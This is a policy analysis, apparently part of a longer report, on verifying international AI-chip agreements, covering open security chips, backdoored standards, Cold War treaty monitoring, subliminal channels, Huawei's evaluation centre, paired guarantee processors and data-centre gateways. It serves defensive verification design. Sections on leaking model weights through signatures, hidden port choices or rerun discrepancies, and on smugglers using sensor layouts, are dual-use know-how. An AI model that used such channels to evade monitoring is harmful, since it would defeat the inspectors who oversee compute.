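Existing commercial security processors would be quicker to adopt, but Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, doubt that they are good enough for a treaty. Chip companies rush products to market and cut corners on security testing, and their customers usually can't judge the result. Aarne and Petrie would prefer to build on open-source projects such as OpenTitan, Caliptra and seL4. All three are in use or on their way into products, but none gives an inspector a completely open system.

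OpenTitan, the best-known open security chip, is a design for a complete root-of-trust chip. Google launched the project in 2019 with lowRISC, a British non-profit company that now runs it. In 2025 the Taiwanese company Nuvoton began making production chips, first for Google's Chromebook laptops. Anyone can download the digital logic, the firmware and the tests. However, the public version contains only a stand-in for the analogue block that detects abnormal voltages and other signs of tampering, and the manufacturer's memory circuits and production data are also closed. Some of the sensors are therefore secret, for commercial reasons or for the reasons that supporters of secrecy give.

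Caliptra is a root of trust that companies build into their own larger chips, where it checks and records the firmware that the chip starts with. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022, and its logic and firmware are public. Nvidia, whose chips China questioned, has therefore already helped to publish a root of trust. Caliptra is at an earlier stage of use than OpenTitan, and its backers are introducing it mainly in data-centre chips. Each company that uses it supplies the surrounding circuits, including the memory that holds the chip's secrets and the physical source of its random numbers. Those circuits usually stay closed, and a state that distrusted the company would want to inspect them too.

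seL4 is software: a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that decides which programs can use which parts of a computer. In 2009 its developers in Australia completed a mathematical proof that its code does what its specification requires, and they published the code and proofs in 2014. Boeing has flown it in an unmanned helicopter as part of an American military research programme, and the Chinese carmaker NIO uses it in its cars. A company's choice of software for a car does not tell us what Beijing would accept in a treaty, but it does show that Chinese engineers will build on foreign security software when they can check it. The kernel itself has no closed part. The proofs assume, however, that the processor underneath works correctly, and companies often run seL4 on proprietary processors with proprietary drivers and applications.

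A guarantee processor could combine such parts, for example by running seL4 on an open chip design. Aarne and Petrie note that projects of this kind usually have few resources, and that governments and philanthropists could easily fund them better. Funding alone would not open the analogue sensors or the manufacturer's production data, because the companies that own them would have to agree.

### Public designs that other people still distrusted

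Readers of a published design may still be unable to find its flaws. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers for cryptographic keys. The method used two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and the standard gave their values without showing how they were chosen. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the points could know a secret number e for which P = eQ. Anyone who knew e could predict the method's future output from a small sample of it.

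Nobody else could feasibly calculate e from P and Q. Readers had the complete design but could not tell whether anyone held the secret number. In the earlier calculation, q would be close to 100 percent, because a reviewer could study the standard for years without being able to prove or rule out a backdoor.

In September 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST advised against using the method that month and dropped it from its draft guidance the following April. The weakness may have helped others too. In December 2015 the network equipment company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers discovered that somebody had replaced Juniper's point Q. The change would have let whoever made it read protected traffic.

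Because the design was public, two outsiders, Shumow and Ferguson, were able to examine it and found the possible backdoor about a year after publication. Their warning gave a cautious government grounds to reject the standard. But it did not prove that the backdoor existed, and NIST kept the method in its standard for more than six years afterwards.

Aarne and Petrie also mention DES, the American encryption standard of 1977, which people suspected the NSA of weakening in a similar way. That suspicion was partly mistaken. The key was too short, but anyone could see that from the start. The designers had also published the cipher's internal tables without fully explaining them, after consulting the NSA. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful method of attacking ciphers, and the tables turned out to be unusually resistant to it. Don Coppersmith,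 one of the designers at IBM, confirmed in 1994 that the team had known about the method in the 1970s and had chosen the tables to resist it. People had distrusted a sound choice of tables for well over a decade because the designers would not give their reasons for it.

Another difficulty is that a state may want its own design even when it can inspect a foreign one, as China did with the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM is a security chip, found in most modern PCs, that stores keys and records which software the computer has started. An industry consortium led largely by American companies published its specification, but China still developed its own version, the Trusted Cryptography Module, and issued a standard for it in 2007 that used Chinese encryption algorithms. China wanted to control the cryptography on its computers and to have Chinese companies make the chips.

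China's rejection of the TPM is weaker evidence against open designs than it may seem. The TPM specification describes the commands a chip must accept and how it must respond, but most manufacturers keep the circuits and firmware that carry out those commands secret. China therefore turned down mostly closed chips with a public interface. The later TPM 2.0 specification lets manufacturers choose among algorithms and supports the Chinese ones. Part of China's objection may have been that it had too little say in the original specification.

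### Justifying each choice together

To guard against hidden weaknesses, Aarne and Petrie propose that experts from both sides go through the design together and that its designers justify each choice over the alternatives. A reviewer would then only have to find a choice that the other side could not explain, rather than the backdoor itself. Reviewers of Dual_EC_DRBG would first have asked where P and Q came from. An honest designer could have derived them by a published procedure from a number nobody controls, such as the digits of pi, which would have left no practical way to plant a known e.

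States that are still suspicious may insist on designing a new mechanism together from the beginning. This would also address the complaint that the TPM case suggests, since China would help choose the algorithms and decide what the mechanism should do. States that cannot design one together might each supply a processor and require the two processors' outputs to match.

DES shows why governments may resist explaining their design choices. Coppersmith said the designers kept their reasons secret because disclosing them would have revealed an attack method that also worked against other ciphers. A joint review of a secure enclosure would run into the same problem. To justify a sensor's position, an engineer has to say which attacks it is meant to catch, and the other side may work out which attacks it would miss. An American laboratory that knows a good way to open enclosures may accept a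 worse design rather than explain honestly why a better one is needed.

Joint review is also least reliable for physical defences. Reviewers can check much of a processor's logic and firmware mathematically, as the seL4 team did with its kernel, but they have no comparable method for sensors and barriers. For example, engineers might be able to defend several settings for a voltage sensor. A designer who secretly knew of an attack that one setting would miss could then argue for that setting without arousing suspicion. Aarne and Petrie think the enclosure may be the part that most needs a new joint design. Both sides would then need to monitor the factory, because even a design they had justified line by line would protect neither of them if the manufacturer built something else.

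## Showing the design to a rival without publishing it

In controlled disclosure, a manufacturer lets a rival state's experts study its design without publishing it. The two sides agree who the reviewers will be and what they may copy or take away, and nobody else sees the design. Chinese engineers could then look for backdoors in an American location check, while the brokers who send chips through Malaysia would learn nothing about it. American engineers faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when they had to design a monitoring device that the Soviet Union would accept on its own soil.

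### Seismic stations in the Soviet Union

A treaty banning all nuclear tests would need a way to detect underground explosions. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, had designed seismic stations to sit in boreholes in the Soviet Union and send their readings to the US. Gustavus Simmons, in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, describes two demands that were hard to reconcile. The US, as the inspector, needed readings that the Soviets could not forge, because otherwise they could replace the record of an explosion with that of a quiet day. The Soviets, as the host, needed to read everything the station sent, to check that it wasn't transmitting other intelligence along with the seismic data. Encrypting the readings would have satisfied the Americans, but the Soviets could not have read them.

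In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise that authenticated the readings without encrypting them. The station would send each reading followed by a short code, calculated from the whole reading and a secret key that only the station and the inspector would have. If the host changed any part of the reading, the code would no longer match, and the host could not calculate a new one without the key.

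The host could read the data at once, but the code looked like random digits and might have contained a hidden message. The inspector would therefore hand over the key afterwards, so the host could recalculate the code and check that it matched. To hide a message in the code, the inspector would need to find a key that produced the digits it wanted. A host trying to forge a reading would face the same mathematical problem, so both sides had the same reason for confidence. With a new key for each short block of data, the host would have to wait only about as long as a signal takes to travel to the inspector and back by satellite.

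Public-key cryptography, first published a few years later, removed the wait. The station would use a secret key to encode each message, which contained the reading, the station's number, the date, the time and a message number. The host would have the matching public key, which could decode messages but not create them. The host could hold each message briefly to decode it and check that it contained nothing unexpected before sending it on. The inspector would decode the same message and accept it only if it contained the expected details. If anyone tampered with the station, it would erase its secret key.

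The amount of expected detail determines how hard a message is to forge. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gives the example of a 48-bit message followed by 16 zeros. There are 2⁶⁴ possible strings of 64 bits, and only 2⁴⁸ of them decode to something that ends in 16 zeros. A forger who submits a random string therefore succeeds with probability

2⁴⁸ / 2⁶⁴ = 1 / 65,536.

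Each extra bit of expected detail halves the forger's chances.

Engineers later used the idea in the monitoring network for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A Sandia report from that year, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations. The stations now authenticate their data at source, according to the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Putting the CTBT into practice*.

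The method protects the data but not the station that collects it. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons assumed that the station was trustworthy and considered only attempts to manipulate what it sent. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes the physical design. Engineers would put the seismometers in a steel tube and fill the borehole around it with concrete, so that the seismometers would probably detect anyone trying to dig them out.

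Anderson adds that if one side built the station, the other would suspect it of having hidden functions. Under some proposals, one side would build several stations and the other, the host, would choose a sample to dismantle. If one station in ten had a hidden function and the host dismantled nine at random, the host would miss it one time in ten. The host would also learn from the nine how the tenth was built, so this check is a form of controlled disclosure.

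The Soviets could also dismiss evidence of a real test as an American forgery, because the US would hold the secret key and could create valid messages itself. Simmons's final design had the host, the inspector and any outside arbiter each authenticate the data with their own equipment, so nobody could forge a message undetected unless all of them colluded.

### Messages hidden in valid signatures

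Every added signature was another place to hide information. Some signature schemes allow many valid signatures for the same message, and a device can use its choice among them to pass information to a receiver who knows what to look for. The host's check succeeds whichever one the device sends. Simmons called this a subliminal channel and showed that, in several signature schemes, it could carry as much information as the open message.

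*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces their discovery to a 1978 American proposal. According to Anderson, the US would have moved 100 missiles around among 1,000 silos and let the Soviets confirm the number without learning which silos were full. A Soviet sensor in each silo would have sent one signed bit, meaning "full" or "empty". Ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify the silo, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The Soviets could then have aimed at only the 100 full silos instead of all 1,000.

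The US never used the scheme. ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) mentions a reader who doubts parts of Simmons's story about its background, but the mathematical finding does not depend on that story. Anderson's remedy is a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, so the device cannot choose between signatures.

A location check for AI chips could have the same weakness. Suppose a chip answers one ping an hour and each signature has room for 32 hidden bytes. The chip could leak about 280 kilobytes a year, and 10,000 chips could leak 2.8 gigabytes. At that rate, stealing the weights of a trillion-parameter model, which take up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, would take more than 350 years. But a single reply could carry an encryption key, and a few days of replies from all 10,000 chips could carry a good deal of a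 company's training code.

China could reasonably insist on a scheme with one valid signature per message. It could also check each reply before letting it leave the data centre, as the Soviets could have done with seismic readings. A modern processor can check a signature in about a tenth of a millisecond, which adds only 10 km to the chip's possible distance from the landmark. For these checks, China would need the message format and the public key but not the layout of the chip's sensors. It would need to see more of the design to look for a hidden shutdown command.

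### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

Inspectors who want to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead need equipment that passes two tests, one for the inspector and one for the host. Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, sets out the inspector's test. The hardware and software must report accurately on the object, and the data must come unaltered from the agreed equipment at the agreed time. The host needs the equipment to be safe to use near a weapon and to keep the weapon's design secret. Equipment can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a detector that displayed every measurement might satisfy the inspector but reveal the design.

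An information barrier is meant to pass both tests. It sits between the detector and the display, compares the full measurement with criteria that both sides have agreed on, and shows only whether the object meets them. The inspector cannot be given the full measurement. The UK government (2010) explained that unrestricted access to warheads would breach the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and reveal national secrets.

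The UK, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began developing a barrier together in 2007, aiming to make it robust, simple and fairly cheap. In 2009 they built a prototype in each country from a jointly agreed design, and they completed a second joint system in 2010, according to the UK government (2012). The teams also practised inspections with the roles reversed, in which Norway played a nuclear-armed state and British inspectors monitored the dismantling of a mock weapon.

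The exercises showed that engineers from two states could agree on one design and that each state could build it. The teams avoided the hardest part of the problem by measuring cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, instead of weapon material. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* explains that this let them discuss every technical question freely. It also states that success requires both parties' full trust, and that jointly controlled procedures, as well as hardware, can protect the measurements.

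Britain and Norway are also allies, and neither had much reason to cheat. The barrier had one simple job, which makes it hard to compare with an Nvidia H100, a chip with 80 billion transistors. The guarantee processor in the flexHEG proposal would be a closer equivalent to the barrier, because it would report whether a training run stayed under a limit without revealing the model.

Some of the procedures could carry over to a review of chip designs. The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative worked on "managed access", which means planning what visitors without security clearance may see in a sensitive building and how to protect everything else. A chip maker could use similar rules for a room where foreign engineers study its drawings. A device called the Red Box, which American researchers have been developing, could also help with the data that a mechanism sends out. According to *Novel Authentication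 of Monitoring Data*, it would let the host review the data and black out parts while the inspector could still confirm the rest was genuine.

### What the US told Moscow about nuclear locks

The US has also told a rival about the security systems on its own weapons. Since the 1960s it has fitted many of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent a weapon from detonating without a code. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech that was partly meant for the Soviets. A Soviet weapon fired by accident or by a rogue officer would have been a disaster for the US too. McNaughton explained what the locks were for, but the US kept their detailed design secret.

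In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares this episode with later ones and argues that sharing is easier when a technology is simple, because the recipient can do a lot with the general idea. With more complex safety systems, engineers have to pass on practical knowledge that documents do not contain, and detailed conversations could reveal how the weapons work. Such sharing succeeded with Russia after the Cold War, when scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had got to know and trust each other.

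A 1994 agreement let those laboratories exchange unclassified information on warhead safety and security. The US also gave Russia equipment for moving warheads safely, including armoured blankets and improved railcars. It did not share the designs of its warheads or the details of their locks. Talks on exchanging classified data about the two stockpiles stalled in 1995.

American officials were more cautious with other countries. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that the Clinton administration had declined to share the lock technology with China and the Bush administration had declined to share it with Pakistan. Officials feared that sharing it would reveal too much about American weapons. Some Pakistanis also feared that American-made locks would contain a hidden kill switch.

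The US could safely describe its locks partly because it had designed them to stay secure even if a thief knew how they worked. They were believed to meet a standard, quoted by Anderson, that a thief with the weapon, a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory should still be unable to detonate it without the code. This is Kerckhoffs's principle applied to hardware, and it suggests that a physical mechanism's security need not depend on a secret design. But the weapons laboratories had almost unlimited budgets, soldiers guarded the weapons, and some of the locks' defences would wreck the weapon to stop a thief from using it. Even with these advantages, Anderson notes, the US still keeps many details of how it builds its systems secret.

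Another reason these exchanges are weak evidence about chips is that the Soviets and Russians were learning to protect their own weapons, which they wanted to do anyway. They did not have to trust an American device that reported on them, and they gained nothing by defeating the safety systems they had learned about.

### Microsoft's source code in Beijing

Microsoft's case is closer, because China was deciding whether to rely on a foreign product. In January 2003 the company launched its Government Security Program, which lets governments read Windows source code under a confidentiality agreement. China joined the following month. Officials could read most of the code over a secure connection but had to visit Microsoft's headquarters to see the most sensitive parts. In 2016 Microsoft opened a centre in Beijing where officials could examine the code and test its products.

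China remained wary of Windows. In 2014 it barred Windows 8 from new central government computers. Microsoft then worked with a state-owned company, China Electronics Technology Group, on a version of Windows 10 for the Chinese government that could use Chinese encryption. Procurement guidelines issued in December 2023 still favoured Chinese operating systems. As with the Trusted Platform Module, China wanted control and domestic suppliers as well as a chance to look for backdoors. However, Chinese agencies used Windows for most of this period, and access to the code may have made their use of it easier to defend.

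There is no public evidence that the government programme leaked Microsoft's code, but other confidential arrangements failed. In February 2004 part of the Windows 2000 code appeared online, and investigators traced it to Mainsoft, which had a licence to use it. Within days, somebody who had read the code published a flaw in Internet Explorer. Microsoft also ran a scheme that gave security firms early warning of flaws. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

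### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain examined Huawei's products in more depth than this. In 2010 the Chinese telecoms equipment maker opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where British experts could study the equipment it sold to British networks. Huawei's British subsidiary owns the centre, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a British government agency, directs its work, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*.

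The reviewers found many faults. The 2019 report described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering but did not attribute them to the Chinese state, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). A year later the board reported a flaw "of national significance", which Huawei had fixed before anyone exploited it, and again did not blame the Chinese state. A deliberate fault would be hard to recognise among so many others.

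The reviewers also struggled to confirm that the code they read was the code in use. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the version that a machine runs. If the centre compiled Huawei's source code and got exactly the binary installed in British networks, it would know that it had reviewed the right code. At first it could not reproduce the binary. This did not prove that Huawei had altered anything, because the same source code can produce different binaries if the compiler's version or settings change. But the centre could not be sure what the networks were running, even if its experts had read every line of the source code.

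Progress was slow. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* says that early on, the centre and Huawei had got one product out of four to compile repeatably into the version Huawei distributed. The NCSC wanted every Huawei product in the UK to compile this way. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported sustained progress on matching binaries during 2020 but no overall improvement in software quality.

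By then the government had decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. In July 2020 it ordered operators to complete the removal by the end of 2027, after American sanctions cut Huawei off from its usual chip suppliers. The NCSC judged that it could not vouch for equipment built with replacement parts. Although it had had access to Huawei's code for ten years, it could not use that access to determine what the next version would contain.

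A maker of chip security mechanisms could avoid part of this trouble by making its firmware compile identically every time. Reviewers could then compile it themselves and compare the result with what the chips run. The circuits are harder to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists matching a scanned chip to its design among the unsolved problems.

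Reviewers can also have motives of their own. The Shape of Code's *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019), a blog post, noted that the centre's staff need Britain's most thorough security clearance. It speculated that their real job might be to find flaws that British intelligence could use for spying. A government that reviews a rival's design has to decide whether to report each flaw or keep it for later use.

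### What a rival's reviewers would learn about a chip

Simmons's stations could use a publicly known method because only the keys had to be secret. If a chip's protection depends partly on a secret sensor layout, it loses some of that protection when a rival reviews the design. An independent smuggler would learn nothing from the review, but if the Chinese government sponsors attempts to defeat the chips, its reviewers would give it the information that secrecy was meant to keep from it.

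In the earlier scoring example, the chip scored 29 with a closely guarded layout and 24 with a public one. After a controlled review, it would still score 29 against an independent smuggler but only 24 against anyone the reviewing state helped.

The harm depends on what the state does with the layout. A national laboratory could probably work out the layout from purchased chips, so a review might save it only some time and a few million dollars. Smugglers would benefit more. In the earlier invented example, knowing the layout let a smuggler break even with 112 chips instead of 334. A government that wanted more chips for its companies could quietly pass the layout to a few brokers. The US would find this hard to prove, because the brokers could have learned it by taking chips apart.

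Confidentiality rules also protect a sensor layout less well than they protect source code. An engineer who has spent a week with a chip's drawings could remember which sensors it has and roughly where they are, and write this down afterwards, whereas nobody can memorise the tens of millions of lines of code in Windows.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of reviewers. If each of n reviewers independently has a probability r of leaking the layout in any year, the chance of at least one leak in t years is

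1 − (1 − r)ⁿᵗ.

Suppose each reviewer independently has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking the design each year. The chance of a leak within five years is then about 22 percent with 10 reviewers and about 71 percent with 50. A small team lowers this risk but is more likely to miss a backdoor.

Controlled disclosure may also alert the designers to fewer flaws than publication would. Independent researchers who study a published design often report the flaws they find. Chinese government engineers who found no backdoor but noticed a gap between two sensors could approve the design without mentioning the gap. Reviewers from neutral countries might report it, but adding them would increase the number of people who could leak the layout.

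The manufacturer could limit the damage by using a different sensor layout in chips meant for data centres covered by an agreement. Chinese reviewers would then see only that layout, and anything they passed on would be less useful to smugglers handling ordinary exported chips. This would require a second design and another round of testing. It would not protect the agreement itself, because the reviewers would still know the defences of the chips in China's declared data centres, which China would need to defeat to cheat.

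## Designs that need no single component trusted by both sides

Controlled disclosure still requires each state to believe what the other has shown it. Some researchers prefer to divide the mechanism, so that each side builds part of it and can catch or block cheating through the other side's part. If that worked, China could accept an American component without inspecting it, and the US could keep the component's design secret.

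### Two processors that must agree

Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two guarantee processors beside each AI chip, one made by each bloc to the same specification. Everything passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Suppose the American processor has a hidden function that adds stolen model weights to an outgoing message. The Chinese processor produces the message without them, so the device locks and sends nothing. If the Chinese processor undercounts a training run, its count won't match the American processor's. Both sides have to know the specification, but neither has to show the other its circuits.

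The second processor adds to the cost. Aarne and Petrie give an example in which security hardware rises from 5 to 10 percent of the AI chip's cost, adding $1,500 to a $30,000 chip. This is an illustration, not an engineering estimate. In their companion report, Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would tolerate an extra cost of 1 to 2 percent in normal circumstances, 5 percent to satisfy regulations and 20 percent with high-level support. A 10 percent overhead would therefore probably need government backing.

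A component also has to compare the two outputs, and anyone who controlled it could make it ignore a mismatch. Aarne and Petrie would still put this component inside an enclosure that both sides trust. They suggest nesting several enclosures, with each bloc responsible for its own layer.

Cryptography could replace the comparison device for signed statements. In *A Touch of Evil*, Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017) built Myst, a system of 120 smart-card chips that work in groups. Each chip holds one share of a secret key, and a signature is valid only if every chip in the group contributes. An attacker who compromises all but one of the chips, as well as the controller that carries their messages, still cannot obtain the key.

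Two guarantee processors could share a key in this way. Each would contribute to a signature only if its own count matched the statement, so a valid signature would prove that both counts matched. The shared specification and software would still have to be sound, because a flaw in either would affect both processors. If the processors also had to stop forbidden training runs, the switch that stopped the chip would need physical protection too.

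Sharing the key added less than 1 percent to Myst's signing time, but its smart cards took about 517 milliseconds per signature. In a location check, that delay would add more than 50,000 km to the chip's possible distance, so the check would need much faster chips.

A more serious problem is that either side can halt the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that using several makers' processors may increase the risk that a compromised one sabotages the chip. In a crisis over Taiwan, the American processors in China's data centres could stop responding, and every AI chip beside them would lock. Chinese processors could do the same in American data centres. The threat of retaliation might deter both governments, or both might lose the use of their chips.

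If t processors share a key and any k of them can sign, then k dishonest processors can forge a signature and t − k + 1 can block one. Two processors are therefore not enough, because a single dishonest one can either forge signatures (if k = 1) or block them (if k = 2).

| Processors (t) | Needed to sign (k) | Dishonest processors needed to forge | Dishonest processors needed to halt |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
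| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With two processors, one side acting alone can always either forge or halt. Adding a third processor and having the three vote, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, fixes this. But the third would have to come from a maker that neither bloc expects to side with the other, so the blocs would again need something they both trust. If the mechanism only does verification, a processor that stopped responding would leave a training run without a certificate, but the chips would keep working.

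### Enclosures built by the other side

Aarne and Petrie also describe a crossed arrangement, in which the US builds the secure enclosures for chips that China uses, and vice versa. A state that builds the enclosures for its own chips might leave a weakness for its own engineers to exploit. Here, each state wants the enclosures it builds to be as strong as possible, because the other state is the one that might try to open them. The arrangement also avoids the cost of duplicating every part.

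The host still has to worry about backdoors in the enclosure, but Aarne and Petrie think it could deal with many by denying the builder the access needed to exploit them. For example, China could keep American staff away from the chips and block any signals to or from the enclosure. It might then accept an enclosure whose sensor layout it had never seen. But these measures would not stop a hidden timer, and China would learn the layout if it dismantled a few enclosures to look for one.

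Aarne and Petrie reject the same arrangement for the guarantee processor, which may control the operating licence a chip needs to keep running. If the US built the processors for China's chips, it could leave a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict those chips in ways China did not expect. Isolating the processor would not help much, because it has to handle the chip's data and receive updates to do its job.

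### Jintide: an Intel processor with a Chinese monitor

The Jintide processor line, which Montage Technology sells for servers in China, already combines an American processor with Chinese hardware that checks it. The line came out of a 2016 deal between Intel, Montage and Tsinghua University. It is now in its sixth generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *China gets Intel Xeon 6P Granite Rapids CPUs repackaged with added security*.

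*Jintide* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2019), a set of conference slides by the system's developers, describes an early version. The developers added two chips to the package that holds Intel's cores and modified the memory modules to record traffic. For 100 microseconds at a time, the system recorded everything the processor read from or wrote to memory or exchanged with other devices. It also recorded the processor's internal state at the beginning and end of each period. One of the added chips then replayed the instructions on a model of how the processor should behave according to its manual. It ignored harmless differences, such as an extra memory read, and reported wrong results.

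This check needs a description of what the processor should do, but not its circuit drawings. In one example from the slides, malicious code inside the processor saves an encryption key and later gives it to a hacker's program. The replay does not produce the key, so the results differ. According to the slides, the example illustrates detection, so it is not evidence that Jintide has caught a real backdoor.

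Continuous recording would slow the processor too much, so Jintide takes samples. At one sample every ten seconds, it records 0.001 percent of the time and loses about 1 percent of its performance. Liu and colleagues give a 0.002 percent chance of detecting a threat on one processor at that rate. Across 300,000 processors, the chance that at least one detects it is

1 − (1 − 0.00002)³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8 percent.

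This assumes that the threat is active on all 300,000 servers. An intelligence agency that used a backdoor on only one important server would almost certainly escape detection. Taking ten samples a second would raise the chance of detection on that server to just 0.2 percent and reduce its performance by 23 percent.

These figures come from the developers, whose graph combines measured and calculated results. They also concede that no general rule can detect all attacks. ServeTheHome's *Jintide Security Auditing Platform for Intel Xeon CPUs* describes the system as more like an auditing tool than something for ordinary servers, partly because the added chips use up to 55 watts. It also warns that a monitor with access to all of a server's memory could itself be a vulnerability. The article is a journalist's reading of the slides, and nobody appears to have published an independent test of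 the detection rates.

Jintide has lasted six generations, which suggests that Chinese customers want it, but they may be buying it for its China-approved encryption (Tom's Hardware, *Intel-Tsinghua Jintide Xeon Processor*, 2019) rather than for the checks. Jintide also reassures only the Chinese side. Intel does not ask its customers to prove anything, whereas an American inspector would need to trust what the chip reports about its Chinese owner.

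### A gateway at the edge of the data centre

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes moving the check out of the chip and into a gateway on every cable between a data centre's AI chips and the outside world. The gateway computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the host keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes, and the host has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work to see whether it produces the same output.

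In the gateway, each side watches the other's devices, whereas Baker and colleagues' network taps, an earlier proposal for monitoring traffic, would rely on devices that both sides had vetted. The inspector supplies the processor that computes the hashes, and the host fears that it might also send out secrets. A passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a light beam, therefore gives the host a copy of everything on the cable to the inspector. The host can then recompute the hashes and check that the cable carries nothing else. The host also controls a device that sends the hashes out at regular intervals, so that the processor can't hide a message in their timing. Another splitter lets the inspector check that this device hasn't changed the hashes.

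The host could also try to hide messages. For instance, every internet connection uses port numbers, and a computer that chose between ports 5000 and 5001 for each of 1,000 connections a second could leak about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway replaces such numbers with random ones, but whoever chooses the random numbers could hide messages in them.

Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a joint coin flip. The host and the inspector each choose a number and commit to it before seeing the other's. They then reveal both numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If the host chose 1011 and the inspector 0110, the result is 1101. As long as one side chose at random, the other cannot control the result. Both can then check that the gateway used it.

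The hashes themselves could reveal information to the inspector. AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered one token in a predictable format, the inspector could hash all 200,000 possibilities and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues suggest covering at least ten tokens with each hash, which would make guessing impractical.

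The proposal depends on several assumptions:

- All traffic goes through the gateway. Inspectors would have to make sure that the building had no hidden cable or radio link.
- The host stores everything the gateway hashes. For 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues put this at up to 1,260 petabytes a year, on about €22.5 million of hard drives. They expect that to be less than 1 percent of the data centre's cost.
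- The secure facility can rerun the work accurately without leaking it. Baker and colleagues describe a facility of this kind, in which the inspector would supply and guard the computers and the host would control what left the building.

Accurate reruns are currently the weakest of these assumptions. The same model can give slightly different outputs on different runs, so the facility has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a host could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would leak about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Recent software can make outputs exactly repeatable under fixed conditions, which could nearly eliminate this leak.

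The gateway makes the results of a forbidden computation hard to send out of the data centre, but it does not stop the computation itself or limit secret messages coming in. Deciding whether the declared work is allowed would be a separate task. Nobody has built the complete device yet, although most of the parts are already on sale. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to need only a small team for a few months.

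### Keeping the choice secret instead of the design

The inspector cannot rerun a year of work, so it challenges a random sample of the records. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspector challenges k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which 0.1 percent of the host's records are false and the inspector challenges 3,200 records. The chance that none of the challenged records is false is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4 percent, so the inspector has a 96 percent chance of catching the host. The total number of records makes almost no difference, as long as it is much larger than the number challenged.

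The host can know everything about this procedure except which records the inspector will choose. If it knew the choice in advance, it could keep those 3,200 records accurate and falsify the rest, and its risk of getting caught would fall from 96 percent to zero. The choice therefore works like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle. The inspector makes a new choice for each audit, and it has to stay secret only until the gateway has recorded the hashes, whereas a chip's sensor layout would have to stay secret for years.

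Aarne and Petrie apply similar reasoning to the oversight of chip factories. They would publish the procedures because the most likely attackers are the participating states, which would know the procedures anyway. Independent experts could then look for weaknesses, and random selection would still keep a cheating factory from predicting which chips inspectors would take for imaging.

Choosing records unpredictably requires a good source of random numbers. If the host could predict the inspector's numbers, as the designer of Dual_EC_DRBG could have done, it would know which records to keep accurate. The host, in turn, worries that the inspector will pick records from a customer it wants to spy on and call the choice random. The two sides could address both concerns by choosing the records with a joint coin flip, provided each protected its own source of random numbers.

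The example is less reassuring for the theft of a single model. At 1,260 petabytes a year, 0.1 percent of the traffic is 1,260 terabytes, or 1,260 copies of a one-terabyte model. The host could send out one copy by falsifying less than a millionth of the year's records. A single audit of 3,200 challenges would have about a 0.25 percent chance of catching this. The chance would rise to about 60 percent with 3,200 challenges every day for a year, and to about 94 percent with 10,000 a day.

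Running 10,000 challenges may be practical. If each one meant rerunning a 1,000-token reply, together they would require 10 million tokens, which the data centre produces in a twentieth of a second. But more challenges would not catch data hidden in discrepancies that the facility tolerates, because those records would pass. Until reruns are exact, a host that wanted to steal a model could hide it in those discrepancies, so it would have little reason to falsify any records.

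### Smuggled chips in undeclared sites

A gateway monitors only the building where it is installed. If a broker sends servers through Malaysia to an undeclared warehouse in Shanghai, no gateway records their traffic and the inspector has nothing to challenge. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem out of their proposal.

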